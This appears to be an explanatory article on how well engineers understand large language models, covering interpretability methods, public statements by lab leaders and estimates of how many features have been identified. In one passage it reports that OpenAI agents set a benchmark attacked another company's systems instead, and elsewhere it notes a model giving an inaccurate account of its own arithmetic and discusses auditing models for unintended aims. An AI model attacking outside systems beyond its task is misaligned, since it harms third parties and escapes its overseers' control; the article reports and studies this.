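# Public Estimates of How Much of AI Models Is Understood

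## What engineers know about a language model and what they do not

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, one word at a time, which word is likely to come next. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, the heads of the companies that make these models and researchers who study their inner workings have said publicly that people understand them poorly. Some have given figures for how much is understood, but these are hard to compare because "understanding a model" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a model's makers have some of these in full and others barely at all.

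Two terms recur in the debate. A black box is a system whose outputs people can see but cannot explain. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from what happens inside it.

### From a prompt to the next word

Engineers know the steps a language model follows to produce text. *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview with Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, explains them. The program first turns each word of the prompt (the text a user types in) into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through layers of simple computing units called neurons, with each layer's output becoming the next layer's input. Other parts of the layers, called attention heads, carry information from one word's list to another's. The network then produces a score for every word that could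 come next. The program picks a high-scoring word, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation.

A single neuron does simple arithmetic. For example, one might take in the numbers 3 and 4, multiply them by 2 and −1, and add the results to get 6 − 4 = 2, which it passes on. Given 1 and 4, it gets −2, which is below its threshold of zero, so it passes on 0. The multipliers 2 and −1 are weights, also called parameters, which are set by training and determine how the model processes its input. The neuron's output, here 2 or 0, is its activation. The model computes new activations for each prompt using the same weights.

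Large models have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers therefore start with random weights and train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Further training on examples of good answers then turns the predictor into a chatbot. Nobody writes instructions for adding two numbers or finding a rhyme, but the finished model can do both.

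The phrase people in the field use most often about these systems is that they are grown more than they are built. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credits it to his co-founder Chris Olah in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but nobody designs the exact shape the plant takes. Likewise, developers choose the general design of the network, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these. The metaphor fits the weights well, but it fits the training program less well because engineers wrote every line of it. It also leaves out a large advantage that developers have, since they can read every number in a model, while no gardener can read the state of every cell in a plant.

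### Neurons, features and circuits

If each neuron stood for one thing, engineers could understand a model by reading its numbers. Researchers found some neurons like this in models that process images. Amodei mentions one that detected cars, partly by using other neurons that detected wheels below the car. In language models, a few neurons had a clear meaning, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Image models have such neurons too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of one that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

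The usual explanation for the jumble is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. If each of five neurons stands for one concept, they can hold five concepts. If each concept is instead a pair of neurons that light up together, the same five neurons can hold ten, because there are ten possible pairs. But neuron 1 then belongs to four different pairs, so an observer who sees it active learns little about which concept is present. If two concepts that share no neuron are present at once, four neurons light up, and three different pairings could explain the pattern. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are active at the same time. Researchers still dispute how well this hypothesis fits real models.

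Under superposition the thing to look for is a pattern across neurons. A feature is a pattern of activations that appears to stand for one concept, such as the one for Serena Williams that Anthropic's researchers found in a version of Claude. The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained to break activations into features, few of which are active at once. It rewrites the list of activations *x* as a sum,

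*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, each *f* says how strongly that pattern is present, and nearly every *f* is zero. Its training rewards it for rebuilding *x* accurately and penalises it for using many patterns to do so. Anthropic's researchers used one in October 2023 to extract features from a language model with a single layer, in a paper that their Transformer Circuits Thread lists. Larger models followed. The public website Neuronpedia catalogues features by the thousand, and one that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, carries the label "references to biblical texts and verses". Another language model wrote that label.

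A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of processing. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Researchers draw such chains for a single prompt in diagrams called attribution graphs.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Someone who claims to understand a language model may mean that they know its design and how it was trained. Developers have to know both to build the model. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, calls this knowledge the recipe, which consists of stacks of matrices, a training method that anyone with some calculus can follow, and a written objective. But Gyges points out that nobody can work out from the training code what poem the model will write.

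Or they may mean that they can see every number in it. A person chatting with a commercial model cannot, because that person sees only text. Anyone can download the weights of the Llama models. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI also releases the full training data, the training process and checkpoints (copies saved during training), as the software developer Simon Willison notes. The staff of the company that made a model, and anyone who downloads Olmo, can see all the numbers but still do not know what they mean.

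Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". He meant that researchers can see all the arithmetic in a network but not what it means. Because they can see the arithmetic, they can rerun a model on the same prompt with one thing changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In Nanda's example, researchers ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then which sport Babe Ruth plays, and copy the activations of one part of the network from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to basketball, that part carries the relevant fact.

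The other two kinds of knowledge are scarce. One is what the numbers stand for, which researchers study through features. The other is how the numbers combine to produce a behaviour, which researchers study through circuits. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the steps a model carries out, pursues both. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda compared it to recovering a program's source code, the version people write and read, from the compiled file a computer runs, which is complete but nearly useless to a reader.

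Having all of a language model's numbers does not settle whether engineers understand it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* illustrates this with a car's differential, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics governs every atom of the differential, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. The article is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

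*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for whether someone understands how a network makes decisions. The person must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Running the model does not pass the test, because that reproduces the behaviour without any knowledge of the mechanism. By this standard, understanding comes in degrees, and a person may understand a network well enough for one task but not for another.

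Batson works at the company that made Claude and had access to every number in the model, but he was wrong about how it writes a rhyming couplet. His team gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, which ended in "rabbit". He had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, the feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, and when the team suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

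Gyges raises the possibility that some of what a model does has no explanation shorter than the model itself. If a network has no redundancy, the only accurate account of it is the whole network, which no one can hold in mind. That would limit any estimate of how much people could ever understand. It cannot be true of everything in these models, though. Nanda found that a small network trained on modular addition (adding on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) had learned a method based on trigonometric identities that can be described in a paragraph. Nobody knows how much of a large model can be explained that briefly.

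Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal what it did. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Batson explains this by distinguishing explainability from interpretability. When Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator may say that she was distracted. That explanation makes sense to listeners but need not be causally correct. An interpretation would describe what her knee, swing and muscle fibres did. Batson's team found a similar mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers. It described carrying the one, as schools teach, but it had actually run several processes in parallel, one working out the last digit and others estimating the rough size of the sum. The model had learned the school description from text that people wrote, and its own method from having to get sums right.

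### Deep Blue, and 9.9 against 9.11

For comparison, *If Anyone Builds It* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a machine whose makers had all four kinds of knowledge. The engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, including those it generated as it ran, and predicted with some confidence what changing any of them would do.

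Deep Blue judged a position by checking for about 8,000 chess features. In one table for scoring rooks, a 0 in a certain place meant that an enemy pawn stood on the rook's file, or column, and a 1 meant that none did. Other entries recorded what blocked the rook's way and how close the file was to the centre. The team set most of the values by hand. Before the 1997 match, they raised their scores for the pawns sheltering a king after an automated tool found that they were too low. The engineers still knew what each number meant, because each place in the table had a meaning before it had a value. By contrast, training a language model fills billions of places to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Deep Blue's engineers could not foresee its moves, because it searched far more positions than a person could, but they could trace a move back to its reasons afterwards.

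In 2024, language models asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger wrongly answered 9.11, and they defended that answer if a user asked why. Transluce, an independent research lab, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Meta's small model. The lab had already released a description of every neuron in that model with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Another AI model wrote each description in English from the passages of text that activated the neuron most. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's by the automated measures the lab used.

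In the demonstration, which Yudkowsky watched and recounts, the researchers asked the model to compare 9.11 and 9.9, and it answered incorrectly. They then read the descriptions of the neurons that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest related to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to dates in general, or to Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. A commenter on LessWrong, under *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, reported a similar repair with the same tool. The model had said that there were no r's in "berry", and the active neurons included a cluster related to rupees, which are abbreviated "Rs". When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model counted two r's.

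This evidence is stronger than a plausible story, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. It is still limited, because the question has only two possible answers, and almost any disturbance strong enough to unsettle the model might flip it to the correct one. The natural control would be to suppress equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions and see whether the answer still changes. Interventions have misled researchers before. Nanda described to 80,000 Hours a well-known experiment that edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave train directions to match. The edit seems to have drowned out the old fact without replacing it, since mentioning the tower could then make the model say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Interventions can also be hard to interpret because, as Quanta Magazine reports, when researchers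 switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration and remarked that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. A label saying that a neuron tends to fire on Bible verses is much less informative than the rule that a 0 in Deep Blue stands for an enemy pawn, because the label identifies one thing that accompanies the neuron's activation but not what else the activation does. The repair removed an influence that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but it did not show how the model compares two decimals when it gets them right.

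## Lab leaders and researchers who say the models are not understood

Many people who make or study AI models have said in public that nobody understands them. Few of them had measured anything. They meant different things, from the reason for one wrong answer to the effects of AI on the world, but writers often quote them together as if they had all meant the same thing.

### Pichai and Hinton on television, 2023

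On 16 April 2023, shortly after Google released its chatbot Bard, the company's head, Sundar Pichai, appeared on the American television programme 60 Minutes. The CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, quotes him telling the interviewer, Scott Pelley, that people in the field speak of a "black box" and that "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". He added that researchers had some ideas and were getting better at it. Google had all the weights of its models, so he was describing a lack of understanding, specifically of why a model produces a particular output.

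The example that prompted Pichai's remark was about what a model had been trained on. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, had described a model that could translate Bengali after a little prompting, and Pelley's narration added that it "was not trained to know" the language. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell objected on Twitter that Google had most likely trained it on Bengali, and accused the company of choosing to remain ignorant of the full scope of its own training data (AIwire, 2023). Anyone who has the training text can search it for Bengali without looking inside the network. That search would not show how the model translates, so Mitchell's objection weakens the example but not Pichai's remark about reasons.

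Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make chatbots possible, appeared on the same programme on 8 October 2023, after retiring from Google. His account, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), is more exact than Pichai's. He said that researchers know roughly what a network is doing, but that once things become complicated, "we don't actually know what's going on". He did not specify at what point that happens. When Pelley objected that people had designed the network, Hinton answered that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution.

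Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued with Hinton, annotated the interview on his site. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus rejected Hinton's claims that the systems are intelligent and understand what they say, but agreed that people are rushing ahead with a technology "we don't fully understand".

### Altman in Geneva and other statements of 2024

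Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said in Stanford eCorner's *Unanswered AI Questions* (2024), a clip dated 23 February, that the models are "still like a little bit of a mystery" even to the people who train them. About a minute later in the same answer, she made the stronger claim that when neural networks produce outputs, "we don't know what's happening".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video link to a conference in Geneva on 30 May 2024. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, reminded him that he had said in an earlier interview that he would worry less about AI if people could see what happens inside it, and asked whether OpenAI had solved this. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied, according to the automatically generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*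 (2024). He named a model from Anthropic, a competitor, as the latest progress. Anthropic's researchers had amplified one feature in Claude until the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to almost anything.

Thompson then asked whether this lack of understanding was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman, who had just begun training the next one, gave two reasons to continue. He said people do not understand each other's brains neuron by neuron either, but they can see that someone follows rules and can ask for an explanation. He also said the systems' behaviour was "extremely well characterized". Pichai had made the same comparison with human brains when Pelley asked how Google could release to the public something it did not fully understand.

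Altman's defence relies on research that Quanta Magazine compares to behavioural psychology, in which scientists vary the prompt and watch the answer. This research is useful, but the analogy with people is weakest where he relied on it, because a model's explanation of itself can be wrong, as Claude's account of its own addition was. Behavioural tests also cover only the situations that testers think to create. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had a benchmark to solve attacked another company's systems instead. Those models were far more capable than the ones Altman was defending in 2024, so the episode does not refute what he said then, but it does show that a good description of how one generation behaves may not hold for the next.

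Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who works in mechanistic interpretability, takes the opposite view from Altman. She told Scientific American that trying to make the models better or safer without understanding how they work seems to her "a ridiculous thing to ask ourselves to do". Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than the researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot read out every neuron. This is also a judgement, and there is no common scale for comparing the two kinds of knowledge.

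A week after Geneva, OpenAI's researchers were more specific than Altman, writing in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) that they "don't understand how to make sense of the neural activity" in language models. This concerns what the activations stand for, the third of the four kinds of knowledge set out earlier. Their colleague Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders, made the broadest statement of that year when he said, "it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the sentence without its context. Taken literally, it would also cover the networks' design and training method, but Gao can hardly have meant that, because he has trained sparse autoencoders, which are themselves neural networks.

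### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares count Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the company leaders who acknowledged in 2025 that the field does not understand current AIs. He made a weaker claim to 60 Minutes that April. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said that his staff have theories about which capabilities a system will have, but that what it learns from the data depends on training: "We don't program that in." He was saying that developers cannot fully predict a model's skills. A developer might fail to predict that a model will learn to translate Bengali and still be able to explain afterwards how it does so, just as Deep Blue's engineers could explain moves they had not foreseen. Hassabis did not say in that exchange whether his staff could explain such skills after they appeared.

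In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers described a trained network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". They trained less tangled networks, with far fewer connections, and for simple behaviours found small circuits that people could follow and that were sufficient to produce the behaviour. In a forum post about the same work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they wrote that "a long path" still lay between this and a full understanding of the most powerful models' complex behaviour, but did not estimate how long it would be.

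A news summary of such remarks can claim more than any of the speakers did. On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that "the world's smartest minds" admit they lack full control of their AI, and gave incomplete understanding of it as the reason. They quote Altman, who had written that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". He was talking about the effects of very capable AI, which could be unpredictable even to someone who knew a model's every mechanism. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was talking about control during training when he told them that developers are less able to design specific behaviours than with traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it".

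Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment auditing means checking whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend. He expected that auditors would need new techniques, including some based on interpretability, to keep up.

VandeHei and Allen also report that the volume of evidence was an obstacle. The outside investigators of the July attack had so much of it that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". A person could have read any one of the records but not all of them, and a perfect theory of neurons and features would not have changed that.

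### Two guesses and a school grade

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come "somewhere between 1/50th and 1/5,000th" of the distance it must cover before it can deal with the big problems in AI, or between 2 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The hundredfold range shows how uncertain the guess is.

The guess is tied to a purpose, which makes it more useful than a bare fraction of "understanding", but it has no unit. Counting features found, behaviours explained or dangerous tendencies detected would give a different fraction each time. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say what result would show that the field had reached its goal.

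The fraction also doesn't show how long the rest would take, which depends more on the speed of progress than on which end of the range is right. If the field doubled its progress every year, it would get from 1/50 to the goal in just under six years, and from 1/5,000 in a little over twelve. If it had instead taken ten years to get this far and kept adding the same amount each year, it would need another 490 years from 1/50 and almost 50,000 from 1/5,000.

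For their other figure, Yudkowsky and Soares use the complete knowledge that Deep Blue's engineers had of their program as the standard. They write that all the work on interpretability has achieved "not even one-thousandth" of that level of understanding. They add that this is "not a calculated figure, to be clear, but we stand by it anyway", so it is best read as emphasis. They use the same proportion again when they describe the field's triumphs as one foot of progress up a thousand-foot mountain. Their first guess measures the field against the needs of safety and the second against a fully understood program, so neither can narrow the other. A safety problem might need much less understanding than Deep Blue's engineers had.

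In Frazier and colleagues' May 2025 interview, Batson was asked whether the field was at the level of a third grader or still in kindergarten, and how it would get to high school. "I'd say we're still in elementary school here," he said. Both levels normally fall within American elementary school, so his answer did not choose between them and ruled out only later stages. Batson also doubted that interpretability has a fixed curriculum with a known final year, as school does. He said that asking whether anyone can solve it is like asking whether someone has solved biology or law.

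He was more definite about the speed of progress. Two years earlier, he said, his team was studying a model with a single layer. A year later it could map concepts inside a frontier model but did not know how they fitted together. By 2025 it could follow the steps that one of Anthropic's small production models took on prompts of about a hundred words. He estimated that the field makes as much progress in nine months to a year as most fields would make in ten years. He also thought it advances about as fast as AI itself, partly because his team uses the models in its research.

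If newer models are harder to understand, a field that only matches the pace of AI will stay about as far behind as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think each generation of models is much more complex than the last, and they find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace. Hubinger's remark about auditing, made fifteen months after Batson's interview, is some evidence for their view, though it comes from one person and concerns one task. Batson's sequence of results is evidence that the methods have improved quickly, but it does not show whether people understand a larger share of current models than they did of earlier ones, because the models changed in the meantime.

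Yudkowsky and Soares guess that, as of early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people and 0.01 per cent as much funding as all the work on making AI more capable. If both figures are right, interpretability had about a tenth as much funding per person as capabilities work, which is plausible given what it costs to train large models. Somebody could check these figures, unlike the others, by counting staff and budgets, but they measure effort and are only weak evidence of how much people know.

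### The objection that the mathematics is known

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint posted in May 2026, Olivia Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They see the claim as a form of mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, wrongly applied to a machine. They argue that people know the structure of these networks because people designed and built them, and that people also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function a network is trained to approximate. If people understand how one unit works, they ask, what changes when there are hundreds or thousands?

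For example, no single neuron of the simple kind described earlier can take two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and be active only when exactly one of them is 1. Each input alone would have to push the neuron over its threshold, so both together would push it further over, when it should be inactive. Three neurons can do it. The first adds the two inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1, passing on 0 if the result is negative. The third takes the first neuron's output and subtracts twice the second's. When one input is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. When both are, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

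All three follow the same rule, but what they do together also depends on their weights. A reader can work through the weights here in a minute, but nobody can do that by hand for billions of them.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: the task it carries out, the procedure it follows, and the parts that carry out the procedure. Guest and her colleagues rightly claim knowledge of the task and the parts. The dispute is about the procedure, which matters in practice because knowing it can help predict errors. Someone who knows that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum would expect some of its wrong answers to end in the right digit and be off by ten. They could not predict this from the model's purpose or from the arithmetic of one neuron.

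They concede one gap, which is that people do not understand the data the model has compressed or stored. In their view a network, like a database, only houses data. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because interpretability researchers also say they cannot read what training has put into the model. The two sides still disagree about whether a model does anything beyond storing and retrieving data.

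Arithmetic is a good test of the storage view, and it counts against it. Gyges points out that a model cannot memorise every possible sum, so it must either fail on most of them or learn some way of adding. According to Gyges, the best current account is that language models place whole numbers on a circle or a spiral and add by making one rotation after another. No engineer wrote this procedure. Nobody can yet say how much of everything else a large model does is procedure and how much is retrieval.

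The complaint is fair for some of the wording. An open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models, described digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand". The word "can" implies that the models can never be understood, which the evidence does not support. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for businesses, states that "nobody understands how large language models work", without mentioning the design or the training method. Most of the people quoted above were more careful. Pichai and Batson said that understanding was improving, and Hinton said what he knew before saying what he didn't.

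A commenter under the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* made a different objection, arguing that people who demand this much of the word "understand" would have to say they don't understand many other things they are perfectly comfortable with. Gyges similarly grants that most drivers do not know in detail how their engine works, and that there are medicines nobody fully understands at the molecular level. People can use a thing safely without a theory of it if they have long experience of how it behaves. The lack of a theory matters more when they need to know what a system will do in an untried situation, which Gyges names as one of the situations where ignorance about models is most harmful.

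### What the speakers gain

The word "malicious" raises the question of motive, which others have raised more mildly. In June 2026 the investment firm SignalFire called the idea that "we don't understand AI" a narrative and a persistent theme across the industry (*If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*). A company might profess ignorance because mystery makes its product look powerful, because an unsolved problem attracts research money, or because it hopes to shape the rules that governments write.

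Pichai had reasons of this sort. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, treated his appearance as part of a publicity campaign by a normally press-shy company. They read his frankness about the technology's flaws as an attempt to take the high road. Google's chatbot had just recommended five nonexistent books on inflation to CBS, and the claim that nobody in the field can tell why a model goes wrong was convenient because it made Google look no worse than its competitors.

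Mitchell suspected instead that Google really did not understand its system and had an incentive not to. On this view, Google's fault was doing so little to find out. To show that Google was feigning ignorance, someone would have to produce an explanation that it had withheld. To support Mitchell's charge, they would only have to find a question that Google could easily have answered and did not, such as whether the training text contained Bengali.

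Anthropic's commercial interest is the easiest to document. Its information sheet opens with the claim that nobody understands the models, then promotes the company's own method for finding features. Anthropic says the method could give customers tighter control over outputs and an "audit trail" showing how a model reached an answer, which it recommends to firms in heavily regulated industries such as finance. If regulators required such trails, a company with a lead in producing them would benefit. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, has publicly argued that interpretability is urgent. None of this makes it false that nobody understands the models, and Anthropic admits in the sheet that there is "a lot to do" before the techniques are practical.

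Researchers have a milder version of the same interest. People announcing a new method usually begin with what nobody could do before, and OpenAI's sentence about neural activity introduces a method that had found 16 million features in GPT-4. A reader can allow for this habit without doubting the statements themselves. Researchers also have reason to exaggerate how much they understand, since success wins funding too. Yet Batson used his interview to describe how he had guessed wrongly about the way Claude writes a couplet, rather than to play down what Anthropic did not know.

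A company that sells models can face hard questions if it admits that they are not understood. When Altman said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, Thompson immediately asked why it kept releasing more powerful models, and Altman spent his next answer defending the practice. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had an interest in saying the opposite. It told the American and British governments that the black-box problem had been solved while arguing against rules that might have burdened the companies it invests in.

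Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop building superhuman AI, so a very low estimate of how much is understood supports their argument. But they were not asking for money for themselves. They write that a decade ago they told a large philanthropic foundation it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, because outsiders could expand that field more easily than their own. Hinton had no product to sell by 2023, but he wanted governments to regulate AI and wanted experiments to understand it, and his remarks supported both.

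The most credible testimony that AI models are not fully understood comes from people who dislike the mystique around AI. Marcus thinks that Hinton overrates the systems and could have said that there was little in them to understand, but he agreed that people do not fully understand the technology. Guest and her colleagues wrote a preprint against the idea that neural networks are mysterious, but they left the contents of a trained model off their list of what people know.

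## How many of a model's neurons and concepts have been identified

The most direct way to measure how much people know about a trained model's contents is to count the parts that someone has described. Researchers have done this for neurons and features, with results from under 2 per cent to about 90 per cent. Each result measures coverage, the share of a stated total that a method accounts for. Much of the disagreement comes from using different totals and different standards.

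### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In May 2023 the company's researchers had GPT-4, then its most capable model, write a description of every one. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activation beside each word and asked what the neuron seemed to respond to. Then they gave GPT-4 only the description and some other passages, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each word. Descriptions scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations, up to a maximum of 1.

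The score works much like a correlation, so a description that scores 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activation (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The researchers tested each description on a mix of random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly, and the descriptions of 5,203 neurons (1.7 per cent) scored above 0.7. When they tested the same descriptions on random passages alone, 732 (0.2 per cent) scored above 0.7.

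The researchers reported that descriptions written by human contractors also scored poorly in absolute terms, and that a typical neuron seemed to be polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings.

Five months later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared the 512 neurons of a single-layer model with the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in it. A human rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how clear and consistent their meanings were. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about its meaning, while the median feature scored 12. After results like these, much of the field stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and counted features instead.

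### Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns, each of which is a candidate feature. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on the same 512 neurons. The number of features a team reports therefore depends partly on the dictionary size it chose, within the limits of its computing power.

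When training ends, a dictionary entry is a list of numbers with no name. Researchers name it as they name neurons, by having another AI model describe the passages on which it is most active. Dario Amodei calls this autointerpretability. The Neuronpedia catalogue includes a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Neuronpedia tested the dictionary on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 1.28 million tokens in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled one entry "clean and prepared processing", but a reader can't tell from this whether the entry concerns kitchens, data or chemical plants.

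In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. Lee (2024) pointed out in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that much of the earlier interpretability research had used models too small for practical work, whereas people were using this one. The features the researchers found included some for deception, racism, and making bombs and bioweapons. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary for GPT-4. Both teams counted dead entries, those that stayed inactive throughout a test on millions of tokens.

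| Model | Entries in the dictionary | Share of entries that were dead | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Anthropic's largest dictionary had more than thirty times as many entries as its smallest, but only about eleven times as many in use. It was also twice the size of OpenAI's but had fewer entries in use. OpenAI's researchers had developed ways to keep entries in use, and reported that without them up to 90 per cent could go dead. A dead entry may not be wasted, since a feature for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens would probably look dead in a test on ten million. But Anthropic's researchers expected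 better training to reduce the number of dead entries, so they did not think that most of them represented rare concepts.

Both teams said their lists were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34-million-entry dictionary. This is one of the few cases where they knew the total in advance. OpenAI's researchers wrote that many of their features were active with no clear pattern, and that they had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. They thought a full map of the concepts in a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

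### Thirty million out of a billion

Amodei put a numerator and a denominator side by side in his essay of April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He concluded that the company had found "only a small fraction of what is probably there". He did not do the division, but it is easy to do:

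30 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

Because he wrote "a billion or more", his numbers imply a share of at most 3 per cent. The real share in Claude 3 Sonnet is probably lower.

Amodei's 30 million features come from a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, while his figure of a billion concepts is for a hypothetical small model. He adds that bigger models are even more complicated. If Claude 3 Sonnet held ten billion concepts, 30 million would be 0.3 per cent of them.

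The 30 million also appears to be the size of the largest dictionary, including its dead entries. Counting only the roughly 12 million entries in use lowers the share of a billion to 1.2 per cent.

Some of the live entries are also finer versions of the same concept. Anthropic's researchers found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary became two features in the 4-million-entry dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-entry one. A count of features would include all eleven, although each is about San Francisco. Counting them as one would also be wrong, because the finer features hold some extra information. Nobody has a rule for how finely to divide a concept, and that choice affects the total number of concepts as much as the number found. The share identified is meaningful only if both numbers divide concepts equally finely.

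The billion is the weakest of these numbers. It is a guess, though some reasoning leads to a number of this size. Anthropic's researchers found that whether a concept got its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. Language models have learned many things that rare. But this is an estimate of the dictionary size needed to find them, and the model may not store each one as a separate concept. It could build many of them from more common parts when needed.

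If the guess is too high, the share could be more than 3 per cent. If the model has 100 million concepts, its 12 million live features would be 12 per cent of them. If GPT-4 has a trillion, OpenAI's upper figure, its 15 million live features would be 0.0015 per cent. Finding more features would not settle which total is right, because it would not show how many are left. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, as saying that a large part of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

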